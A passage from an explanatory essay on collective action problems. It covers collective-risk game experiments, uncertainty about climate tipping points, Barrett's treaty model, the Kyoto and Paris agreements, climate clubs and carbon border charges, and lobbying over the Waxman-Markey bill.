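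Weimann and colleagues conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. His theory predicts that people in such groups will give nothing, but in groups of 60 and 100 with a personal return of 2 or 4 cents, people gave between 26% and 39% of their money in the first round. By the tenth round they gave between 3% and 8%, close to his prediction. Giving in the groups of 8 had also fallen, to 13%, so small groups did not reliably succeed either.

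### A target that the group must reach

In a collective-risk game, contributions protect the group only if they add up to a target. Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008 in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Each member of a group of six received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group reached €120, everyone kept the rest of their money, and the €120 paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, everyone had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance, depending on the group, of losing the money they had left.

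Each player's fair share was €20. The table compares what a player would keep if everyone paid that share with what she could expect to keep if nobody paid.

| Risk of loss if the group misses the target | Kept if all pay €20 | Expected if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, a group that cared only about money was right not to pay, and at 50% it had nothing to gain on average by paying. Paying was a good bargain only for the groups facing a 90% risk, and half of them turned it down. The last column is therefore not good evidence that groups fail unless disaster is nearly certain.

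At that risk the game is a stag hunt. If the other five pay their shares, a player who pays hers keeps €20, while one who pays nothing keeps only €4 on average. But a player who thinks the group will fail should stop paying, because her payments are wasted if it does. The players could see what the others gave but could not talk.

Groups did better in later versions of the game that allowed communication. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which three of the six players had to give the maximum for the first three rounds while the other three gave nothing. Without communication, the players who had kept their money went on giving much less than the others. When players could announce what they planned to give, the richer ones promised to make up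 for their low contributions, the poorer ones trusted them, and the group was much more likely to reach the target. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also reports that communication improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. Communication made no difference to committed free riders, but it helped more cooperative players persevere when the group had fallen behind.

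### When nobody knows where the target is

The target in Milinski's game was a fixed sum. In many real problems, such as overfishing or climate change, the damage may become catastrophic past some point, but nobody knows exactly where that point is. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation.

In the experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at €0.10 each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150. Before deciding, each student proposed a group total and pledged an individual contribution, neither of which was binding.

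Without the threat of the €15 loss, this would be a prisoner's dilemma, because even a cheap chip costs the buyer €0.10 and earns her only €0.05, while earning the group €0.50. With the threat, her best choice depends on what the others do. If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, she could save €6 by giving nothing, but the group would then miss the threshold of 150 chips, and she would lose €15 plus the €0.75 that her own 15 chips would have earned her. If the others contribute nothing, she cannot reach 150 alone and should keep her money. A known threshold therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game like the stag hunt.

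If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, each chip after the first 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and with the usual €0.05 she gets back €0.20. An expensive chip costs her €1. The ten members together gain €2 from it, but she would be better off if someone else bought it, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

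The students behaved much as this analysis predicts. When they knew the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than she had pledged. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, nine groups were certain to lose and the tenth had a 7% chance of avoiding the loss. In these groups players pledged almost 16 chips each and gave fewer than 8.

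Uncertainty about the size of the loss therefore has a very different effect from uncertainty about the threshold. Players who did not know how bad the disaster would be still had a good reason to prevent it. When they did not know how much the group had to contribute to prevent it, each player's contribution was unlikely to decide the outcome.

The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the possible thresholds cover a range of *w* chips, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by 1/*w* and is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to the buyer. That exceeds the €1 price of an expensive chip only if *w* is less than about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges above and below this value in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

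| Where the threshold could be | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided disaster for certain | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

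When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that were not certain to escape had at least a 30% chance of doing so. Widening the range by five chips at each end made every group fail. For the group as a whole, the extra chips were worth buying in every row of the table. Players also became less honest as the range widened. When the threshold was known, they used pledges to say what they would do, but when it was very uncertain, they used pledges mainly to get others to contribute.

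### Early warnings

If uncertainty causes the failure, better science might help. In a 2025 experiment, Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40, and if the group contributed less than a threshold amount, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

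The wider range had no effect. The narrower one led people to contribute more. Groups that received it were more than twice as likely to avoid disaster as those that received no warning, but with only ten groups per condition, that difference was not statistically reliable.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger experiment with 750 players. Each group of five had 200 tokens in total. In some groups, the threshold was either exactly 100 tokens or anywhere from 50 to 150. In others, it was either exactly 150 or anywhere from 100 to 200. Uncertainty lowered contributions when the average threshold was 150, but had no significant effect when it was 100. The range was equally wide in both cases, so the difference suggests that people cope better with uncertainty when the solution costs less.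 Uncertainty still put groups at risk when the average threshold was 100, because a contribution of 100 tokens had only an even chance of being enough.

This experiment also tested warnings that the threshold was higher than expected. Some groups began with a threshold between 50 and 150 and learned halfway through that it was close to 150. They then gave much more than groups that received no warning, so they were more likely to pass the 100 tokens they had originally expected to need. But they may still not have given enough to reach the new threshold. Five players who can each give 4 tokens a round can raise at most 100 in the remaining five rounds. A group that had given 60 by halfway needed about 90 more, so almost everyone had to give the maximum in almost every round.

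### What people believe about each other

If many people are conditional cooperators, their beliefs about others can matter as much as their own willingness to contribute. For *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. When asked whether they would contribute 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, 69% said yes. When asked to guess what share of people in their country would say yes, they guessed 43% on average.

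A gap like this can stop willing people from acting. Suppose the 69% would all pay if they expected at least half of the population to pay too. They would pay if they knew the true figure, but they don't because they believe it is 43%. Each of them then sees that hardly anyone is paying, which seems to confirm the belief. In that case, publishing the survey could change behaviour without changing anyone's preferences or the cost of the solution. People in the survey who thought more of their compatriots would contribute were also more likely to say they would contribute themselves, which is consistent with this explanation.

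That correlation has other possible explanations. People may simply assume that others are like them, in which case correcting their beliefs would do less.

A more basic objection is that saying yes to a survey costs nothing, so some people may have given the answer that sounded better. Barrett and Dannenberg's players also made promises that cost nothing, and when the threshold was very uncertain, more than 80% of them gave less than they had promised. The comparison isn't exact, because those players could profit by misleading their group and the survey respondents could not. But if many of the 69% would not really pay, the average guess of 43% might be closer to the share who would.

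### From students to states and companies

These experiments can establish causes in a way that history cannot, because no two treaties or industries differ in only one respect. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only what players knew about the threshold, so that change must have caused the collapse in contributions. A few large countries or companies often decide the outcome of a global problem, so the experiments' small groups are also less of a limitation than they might seem.

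The results are a weaker guide to how much states or companies would contribute. The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment earned $34 on average for about two hours, and those in the German large-group experiments about €15. A sense of fairness may lead a student to give away a few euros but not lead a government or company to spend billions. Governments and companies also have time to gather information and negotiate, and can make some agreements binding.

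Negotiators decide on behalf of other people. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play the collective-risk game for them and could vote them out. Voters tended to choose selfish players, who gave little and relied on fairer players to make up the difference. The fairer players mostly did so. Elected negotiators may therefore be less generous than the people they represent, but this doesn't necessarily cause the group to fail.

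Few of the experiments tested a solution as cheap as those in the opening examples. Fehr and Gächter's project returned 1.6 times its cost, and the projects in the German large-group experiments returned at most 4.8 times. In Milinski's game, a group facing a 90% risk gave up half its money to avoid losing nearly all of it. Only the largest groups in the 1994 experiments had a project that returned 30 times its cost or more. Each contributor in those groups got back at least 30% of what she gave, far more than in the thousand-member example.

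The games also leave out organised opposition. In all of them, every player would have been better off with full cooperation, except where Milinski and colleagues set the risk too low to make paying worthwhile. No player owned a business that the solution would have closed, and nobody could spend money to stop the others from contributing. The experiments can help separate free riding from a lack of assurance, but they provide no evidence on how often a small group of people who would lose from a solution block it when everyone else would benefit.

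## Climate treaties

Barrett and Dannenberg designed their game to resemble climate negotiations, but they set the prices, so players knew that avoiding the loss was worth the money. Real governments have been negotiating since the early 1990s, and people still disagree about what cutting emissions would cost and what it would be worth.

### What the cuts would cost

The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate research, estimated in its Sixth Assessment Report (2022) that measures costing $100 or less per tonne of carbon dioxide could cut annual emissions by at least half of their 2019 level by 2030. More than half of those cuts would cost under $20 a tonne, and some would save money. The cheap options include solar and wind power, energy efficiency, less deforestation and fewer methane leaks. Half of 2019 emissions is about 30 billion tonnes, so if half of that cost $20 a tonne to cut and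 the other half $100, the total cost would be $1.8 trillion a year, a little under 2% of world output at the time. The actual cost would be lower because those prices are upper limits.

The IPCC also compared models of the whole economy, in which limiting warming to 2°C would leave world output in 2050 between 1.3% and 2.7% lower than if governments kept their 2020 policies. For 1.5°C, the loss is 2.6% to 4.2%. World output at least doubles between 2020 and 2050 in all of these models. If it exactly doubled, limiting warming to 2°C would delay the doubling by 7 to 14 months. These figures leave out the benefits of avoiding climate damage, but they also assume that all countries act together from 2025 at the latest, which they did not do.

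The best-known earlier estimate comes from the Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006. He put the cost of stabilising greenhouse gases at about 1% of world output a year, and the cost of doing nothing at 5% to 20%. Two years later he raised the first figure to 2%, because he now thought a stricter target was necessary.

Newer estimates fall on both sides of the IPCC's. Rupert Way and colleagues estimated in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that replacing fossil fuels quickly would save the world trillions of dollars, assuming solar panels, wind turbines and batteries keep getting cheaper at past rates. Richard Tol estimated in *Costs and Benefits of the Paris Climate Targets* (2023) that meeting the Paris targets would cost 3.8% to 5.6% of world output in 2100 and bring benefits of only 2.8% to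 3.2%.

Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist and critic of climate policy, estimated in *Welfare in the 21st century* (2020) that keeping the promises countries made in Paris would cost between $819 billion and $1.89 trillion a year in 2030. That is roughly 1% to 2% of world output, similar to the IPCC's figures. He disagrees mainly about the benefit, which he put at 11 cents per dollar spent. He has since estimated that reaching net zero emissions by 2050 would cost much more, an average of $27 trillion a year over the century, against benefits of $4.5 trillion.

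Both sides point out that the world will be much richer with or without climate action. According to Euronews (2022), Alexandre Köberle and colleagues noted that in the IPCC's previous assessment, consumption grew by 300% to 900% over the century, while cutting emissions cost about 10%. Lomborg expects average welfare to rise to 450% of its present level without climate change and to 434% with it. The cost of cutting emissions and the damage from climate change both look small next to this growth, but that doesn't show which is larger. According to the IPCC, most studies find that the benefits of limiting warming to 2°C exceed the costs, unless the damage is at the low end of the estimates or people care little about the distant future.

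Cutting emissions would cost a modest few percent of world output, but the return is probably smaller than the hundredfold return in some of the earlier examples. On Stern's original figures, the benefit is 5 to 20 times the cost. By Olson's test, a country would then cut emissions for its own sake only if its share of the world's benefit exceeded a threshold somewhere between 5% and 20%. Nearly all countries would fail this test, though a few large economies might pass.

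### Who would pay

A small global cost can still be large for particular countries. The IPCC reports that costs vary widely between regions, depending on their economies and on how the world divides the emissions cuts. Limiting warming to 2°C would also leave fuel in the ground and make some mines, wells and power stations worthless, at a loss of $1 trillion to $4 trillion by 2050. Most of that loss would fall on the countries and companies that own these assets.

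Differences like these make it hard to agree on who should do what. *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons* (Zeckhauser, 2015) illustrates this with a shared pasture. If four farmers each graze four sheep on land that can feed only twelve, the obvious solution is for each to give up one. Now suppose that one farmer has three sheep, another has six, a third has a larger and more valuable breed, and the fourth has an elephant. The first says he already uses less than an equal share of the grass. The second replies that the first has been grazing there for ten years and should cut back first. The third doesn't want to be penalised for raising better animals, and the fourth says his elephant creates more value than all the sheep. Each can defend a rule that suits him, and they never agree.

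Countries can do the same. In 2011, the United States emitted about 19 tonnes per person and China about 8, but China emitted four times as much as the United States per dollar of income. The starting year also matters. China's emissions more than tripled between 1990 and 2011, so a target measured from 1990 would have been far harder for China to meet than one measured from a later year. The United States measured its own Paris target from 2005, when its emissions were higher than in either 1990 or 2011.

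This difficulty is separate from free riding. A country might be willing to do its share if the others did theirs, and still reject every definition of a fair share that the others would accept.

### Why a stable treaty can be so small

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asked how many countries would join a self-enforcing treaty if they were all alike and fairness were not an issue. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

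In a version of his model with 100 countries, cutting emissions costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because a country deciding alone loses 2.5 by cutting, whatever the others do, but each country is 96.5 better off if all 100 cut than if none do.

Countries that sign the treaty decide together and do what is best for the members. Three members would not cut emissions, since each would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3. Four members would, because each gains 0.5. If one of the four left, the other three would stop cutting, and the leaver's gain would fall from 0.5 to 0, so all four stay. A fifth country gets 4 by staying out and only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty therefore has four members and delivers 4% of what full cooperation would.

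The 100 countries cannot keep everyone in the treaty by agreeing that if any one of them leaves, the rest will stop cutting emissions. Nobody would leave if everyone believed this threat, but once a country had left, the other 99 would each gain 95.5 by continuing to cut and nothing by stopping. A country thinking of leaving knows that the others would continue.

In general, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of cutting divided by the benefit to each country.

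| Cost of cutting | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each country if all 100 cut | Share of that gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No treaty needed, all 100 cut | 99.1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 98.5 | 2% |
| 3.5 | 4 | 96.5 | 4% |
| 49.5 | 50 | 50.5 | 50% |
| 99.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 100% |

Every country joins when the cost is 99.5, but then the treaty is hardly worth having. Barrett concluded that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among the world's countries only when they have little to gain from it. When the cost is high, the remaining members would stop cutting if one left, so none leaves. A low cost makes cutting worthwhile for even a handful of members, so the others can leave without ending the cuts. In this model, lowering the cost shrinks the treaty until the cost falls below 1, the benefit a country gets from its own cuts, at which point every country cuts without a treaty.

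Barrett found that repetition does not help large groups cooperate, although it can turn a two-player prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose a country stops cutting emissions for a year and then resumes, and the others are supposed to punish it by not cutting in the year it resumes. While they punish it, each of them gets 1 from that country's cuts. If they forgave it at once, each would get the full benefit of cooperation, which is 0.5 in a group of four and 1.5 in a group of five. The others would therefore carry out the punishment in a group of four but not in a group of five, so the limit is again four countries.

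The exact numbers depend on the strong assumptions that countries are identical, that each either cuts emissions or doesn't, and that none can offer money or threaten trade restrictions. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion with two other models. Other economists have since shown that if costs and benefits take a different form, cheaper cuts can make a treaty larger, and that large treaties can form even when there is much to gain. The claim that a treaty needs a punishment its members would really carry out is more robust.

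### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound industrialised countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty of that kind, and the United States never ratified the protocol.

A country that missed its target under the Kyoto Protocol had to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. But each country was free to refuse a target for that period or to leave the treaty. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when its government said staying in would mean spending about C$14 billion on emission credits. The 36 countries that took part throughout the first period all complied, although nine of them needed credits from elsewhere. Compliance was easy for Russia and other former communist countries because their industries had collapsed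 before the treaty was signed.

This fits Barrett's distinction between breaking a treaty and not being in it. The most harm a member can do to the others by cheating is to behave as if it had left. A treaty that can stop countries from leaving can therefore stop them from cheating, but good compliance among members does nothing to stop countries from leaving. Barrett noted in 1998 that Kyoto had no way to deter free riders, whereas the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) added that Kyoto's limits were too generous, but that tightening them would not help unless a new treaty enforced both participation and compliance.

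The Paris Agreement of 2015 took the opposite approach by letting each country decide what to promise. Almost every country joined. A government has to submit a new pledge every five years, but it faces no penalty for missing the old one. Since joining commits a government to very little, Barrett's argument would lead us to expect wide membership and modest results. Zeckhauser predicted in 2015 that the pledges would fall far short of what was needed.

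Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes, about the same as in 2024. UNEP now considers it inevitable that warming will pass 1.5°C, the lower of the two limits in the Paris Agreement. In its most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. The table compares the emissions cuts in that scenario with the cuts countries have promised, both measured from 2025.

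| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised cuts, if every country keeps its word | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Cuts needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | 18% | 45% |

With the promised cuts, emissions in 2035 would still be 16 billion tonnes above that path and 6 billion tonnes above a path that keeps warming below 2°C, according to the UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges and 2.8°C under present policies. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives 2.6°C and 2.7°C for the same two cases, and says progress has essentially stalled for five years.

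Many governments are also missing targets they set themselves. UNEP's 2025 assessment found that only seven members of the G20, a group of major economies, were likely to meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, and that nine would fall short. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* lists the United States, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom among the nine.

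The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and announced that month that it would also leave the 1992 convention under which both treaties were made. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the American targets from its projections adds 0.06 to 0.07°C of warming by 2100. In Barrett's four-member treaty, the others stop cutting emissions when one country leaves. But the other members of the Paris Agreement have kept their pledges in place, probably because most had promised little that depended on what the United States did.

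Emissions grew more slowly after 2015, by an average of 0.8% a year compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced them. The Paris Agreement may have helped, since regular pledges give voters and other governments something to hold a country to. But solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimists had forecast, and it is hard to say how much of that would have happened without the treaty.

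### Charging countries that stay out

In Barrett's model, countries can punish another country only by emitting more, which also hurts them. But a large importer often gains from a small tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers, so its threat to impose one is easier to believe.

The economist William Nordhaus built on this idea in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of his proposed club would adopt a minimum carbon price, a charge on each tonne of emissions, and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 countries and regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10%. Without a tariff, no club was stable. A tariff of a few percent brought in most or all of the regions when the carbon price was $25, but even a 10% tariff attracted few members when it was $100.

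The club struggles at high carbon prices because the cost of membership rises faster than the price, while the tariff on outsiders stays the same. Doubling the price roughly doubles both the amount a country cuts and the average cost per tonne, so membership costs about four times as much. Going from $25 to $100 makes membership about 16 times as expensive.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate and proposed changing trade law to forbid it. Barrett doubted that tariffs strong enough to work would be credible or legitimate. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) later concluded in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* that tying trade to climate policy creates, at best, a coordination game. The difficulty is getting the club started, because a country that started one alone would have to put tariffs on everybody else, while one that stayed out after most of its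 trading partners had joined would lose much of its trade.

The European Union has come closest with its carbon border charge, which has applied since January 2026 to imported iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers will start paying in 2027, at about the price European producers pay for their emissions, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. The EU is phasing in the charge until 2034, as it stops giving its own producers free emission permits.

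If the carbon price is €75 a tonne and making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a German importer will owe €150 on each tonne of Turkish steel once the full charge applies. If Turkey charged its steelmakers the same carbon price, the Turkish treasury would collect that money instead. The border charge therefore gives other governments a reason to price carbon even if they don't care about the climate.

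Some have moved in that direction. In 2025, Turkey passed a law to set up a carbon market, and China extended its market to steel, cement and aluminium. The United Kingdom plans its own border charge from 2027 and has been negotiating to link its carbon market with the EU's. These governments also had reasons other than the EU's border charge.

India calls the EU's carbon border charge an unfair trade barrier, and Russia filed a complaint against it at the World Trade Organization in May 2025. In a trade deal with the United States that August, the EU promised to look for more flexibility in how it applies the charge to American exporters. Critics of climate clubs had feared this, because a threat is less effective if a powerful country can bargain its way out.

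The EU's charge is also much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff. It covers a few materials, while his would cover everything a country sells to the club. An exporter can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. The charge protects European producers from competitors who pay nothing for their emissions, but it puts only mild pressure on other countries to cut emissions across their economies.

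### Large economies that would gain by acting alone

All of this assumes that no country would find deep cuts worthwhile by itself. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig challenged that assumption in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024). Most earlier studies compared hot and cool years within each country, but Bilal and Känzig used the average global temperature, which is more closely linked to storms, heatwaves and other extreme weather. They estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by 12%, several times more than most earlier estimates.

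Their result changes the answer to Olson's test. They estimate that American clean energy subsidies cost about $80 per tonne of emissions avoided.

| | Damage to the world from one tonne | Damage to the United States from one tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional estimate | $151 | $30 |
| Bilal and Känzig | $1,056 | $211 |

The United States bears about 20% of the damage in both rows. A selfish country would not spend $80 to avoid $30 of damage at home, as in the conventional estimate, but it would to avoid $211, as in the new one. If the new estimate is right, the United States is a privileged group of one for these cuts and should make them even if every other country free rides.

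The weak point is the estimate of the damage. Bilal and Känzig infer the effects of lasting warming from temporary changes in temperature, but people may adapt to permanent warming in ways that they cannot adapt to a single hot year. Ishan Nath, Valerie Ramey and Peter Klenow, in *How Much Will Global Warming Cool Global Growth?* (2024), found that nearly 4°C of further warming would lower world income by around a tenth by the end of the century, a serious loss but much smaller than Bilal and Känzig's figure implies. Such estimates can also be fragile. In 2024, *Nature* published another study that estimated very large losses, and its authors retracted it in December 2025 after other researchers showed that the results depended heavily on faulty data from Uzbekistan.

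Even if Bilal and Känzig are right, countries acting in their own interest would cut emissions much less than would be best for everyone, though much more than conventional estimates suggest. The United States would have reason to make cuts that cost up to $211 a tonne, but the world would benefit from cuts costing up to $1,056. A country that bears 1% of the damage would stop at about $11.

Their result would also make American policy harder to explain. Congress repealed many of the clean energy subsidies in 2025. A country that gains from cutting its own emissions, whatever other countries do, has no reason to free ride, so the explanation would have to be either that politicians did not believe the new estimate or that domestic opponents were strong enough to get their way.

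### Many efforts instead of one treaty

Elinor Ostrom thought waiting for a global treaty was a mistake. She won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009 for showing that fishers, farmers and others who share a resource often manage it well without a government forcing them to. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009), she argued that cities, states, companies and households could begin cutting emissions at once, each at its own level.

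Her case rests partly on local benefits. Burning less coal gives a city cleaner air, and insulating a house lowers its heating bills, whatever happens to the climate. Her case also rests on trust, which people build more easily when they know each other and can see what others are doing. If many places try different policies, others can also copy the ones that work.

In Barrett's model, countries cut emissions without a treaty if the local benefits are large enough. Suppose cutting emissions still costs a country 3.5 but also brings it cleaner air worth 2.6. The net cost is 0.9, less than the country's own benefit of 1 from a better climate, so all 100 countries cut. If the cleaner air is worth only 2, the net cost is 1.5 and no country cuts alone. The stable treaty then has two members instead of four, so moderate local benefits make it smaller.

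Ostrom acknowledged that small efforts can undermine each other. If one city makes its factories pay for their emissions, a factory may move to the next city. If a national scheme fixes the total number of emission permits, a state that cuts its own emissions may leave more permits for the others. Dividing one treaty into several doesn't remove the temptation to free ride either. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* describes a model in which, when there are many countries, Barrett's result holds for two agreements as well as one.

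Splitting the problem by subject may work better than splitting it by region. Barrett recommended separate but linked agreements for different gases, since an enforcement method that suits one gas may not suit another. Separate agreements also let countries that cannot agree on coal make a deal on an industrial chemical.

Solar power is probably the best evidence for Ostrom's view, although national governments made much of the progress. Germany paid generous subsidies for solar panels when they were still expensive, and China later built factories to mass-produce them. The cost of solar power fell by about 85% between 2010 and 2019. No treaty required this, and both countries had commercial reasons, but every other country can now buy the cheaper panels.

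In Barrett's terms, falling prices like these can make cutting emissions cost a country less than the country itself gains. That seems to have happened for much of the world's new electricity. According to Climate Action Tracker, clean sources met all of the growth in electricity demand in 2025. But making steel and cement without emissions still costs most producers more than they would gain.

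## A US climate bill and a global shipping charge

A country can stay out of a climate treaty, but a company cannot opt out of its own country's laws, and a cargo ship has few ways to avoid a rule that most of the world's ports enforce. In 2009 and 2010, the US Congress considered a bill that would have limited emissions from almost every large polluter in the country. Since 2025, governments have been arguing over a charge on emissions from almost every large ship in the world. Both measures would have bound everyone they covered, so companies could not have free-ridden on each other. Both won a majority in at least one vote, but the bill never became law and the shipping charge is still not in force.

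### Why a few losers can beat millions of winners

If a law cost ten firms a total of $500 million and brought 100 million households a total of $1 billion, the country would be $500 million better off. But each firm would lose $50 million, while each household would gain $10.

Suppose that every $100,000 spent on lobbying moves the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. One point is worth $500,000 to each firm, so a firm would pay for it even if the other nine did nothing. The same point is worth ten cents to each household and $10 million to all of them together, a hundred times what it costs. But a household that gave $10 to a campaign for the law could expect to get back a thousandth of a cent.

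This is Olson's argument about small and large groups, applied to politics. The firms have a free-rider problem too, since each would like the others to do the lobbying, but it is much milder because each firm has a tenth of the total stake and the ten can easily see which of them is holding back. Most industries already have a trade association, which can take on one more campaign at little extra expense.

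The economist George Stigler took the argument further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something that industries buy from politicians with votes and campaign money, and expected them to use it to win subsidies and keep out competitors. In his account, voters do little to resist because learning about a small loss takes more effort than the loss justifies, and because they must judge a candidate on many issues at once. As evidence, he compared American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks, and to set lower limits where railways depended on short journeys, the ones on which trucks competed best.

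The theory doesn't explain every case, since governments do pass laws that hurt small, rich industries, such as heavy cigarette taxes. Households have votes, and a politician can build a reputation on a cause that none of them would campaign for alone. Supporters can also compensate the losers. If the law in the example charged each household $6 and gave the $600 million to the firms, each firm would gain $10 million overall and each household $4. But the firms would then have a reason to exaggerate their losses, just as the members in Mailath and Postlewaite's model had a reason to understate their gains. They might also doubt that later governments would keep paying.

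### The Waxman-Markey bill

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009 is better known by the names of its sponsors, the Democrats Henry Waxman and Edward Markey. It would have capped emissions from power stations, factories and fuel suppliers at 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. A company would have needed a permit for each tonne it emitted. Companies could have traded these permits, so one that could cut emissions for $10 a tonne would have done so and sold its spare permits to one whose cuts would have cost $50 a tonne.

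The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, put the net cost in 2020 at $22 billion, or about $175 per household, which was about 0.2% of after-tax household income. The poorest fifth of households would have had a net gain of about $40 each, because the bill gave them some of the permits' value.

The estimate left out the benefits of a cooler climate, and those benefits were harder to campaign on than the $10 in the example. For its $175, a household would have shared in slightly less warming, a benefit spread over the whole world and many decades. Many of the people who would have benefited lived abroad or were not yet born, so they could not vote for US senators. Opponents could also truthfully tell most American voters that the bill would cost them money.

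The House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212 in June 2009. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 of the 100 votes to end debate, and the Democratic leaders gave up in July 2010 without holding a vote. *Political lobbying and climate policy*, from emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, lists the usual explanations: the Democrats lost their 60-seat majority after the death of Edward Kennedy, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was on the rise.

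### Measuring what the lobbyists achieved

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago. The effect of the lobbying is hard to measure because nobody can rerun the vote without it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated that effect in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*.

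Meng and Rode (2019) first estimated which companies would gain or lose from the bill by comparing share prices with its odds of passing in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. For example, if the odds fell from 50% to 40% and a coal company's shares rose by 2% more than other shares, investors apparently expected the bill to cut the company's value by about 20%. As Skeptical Science explains, this method doesn't rely on what companies say about themselves, which may not be accurate. Meng and Rode then matched these estimates to the companies' lobbying records.

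Companies with more at stake spent more, and those that expected to gain lobbied too. A company with many nuclear power stations, for instance, would have benefited because its coal-burning rivals would have had to pay for permits. Exelon, the largest nuclear operator in the country, left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed climate legislation.

But the companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively. Meng and Rode estimated, using a game-theoretic model, that lobbying by both sides lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* puts the chance at 55% without lobbying and 42% with it. Meng and Rode put the expected cost to society at $60 billion, which implies they valued the bill at about $460 billion. Companies on both sides together spent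 little more than 1% of that $60 billion on lobbying.

These figures suggest that lobbying probably did not decide the bill's fate. The bill had a 58% chance of failing with lobbying and would have had a 45% chance without it. Given that it failed, the chance that lobbying made the difference was about 13 in 58, or 22%. This estimate depends heavily on the model, because Congress decided on the bill only once.

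The true influence of organised opponents may have been greater. Share prices don't cover privately owned companies, and lobbying records don't include campaign donations or advertising. A senator from a coal state might also have opposed the bill without hearing from a lobbyist.

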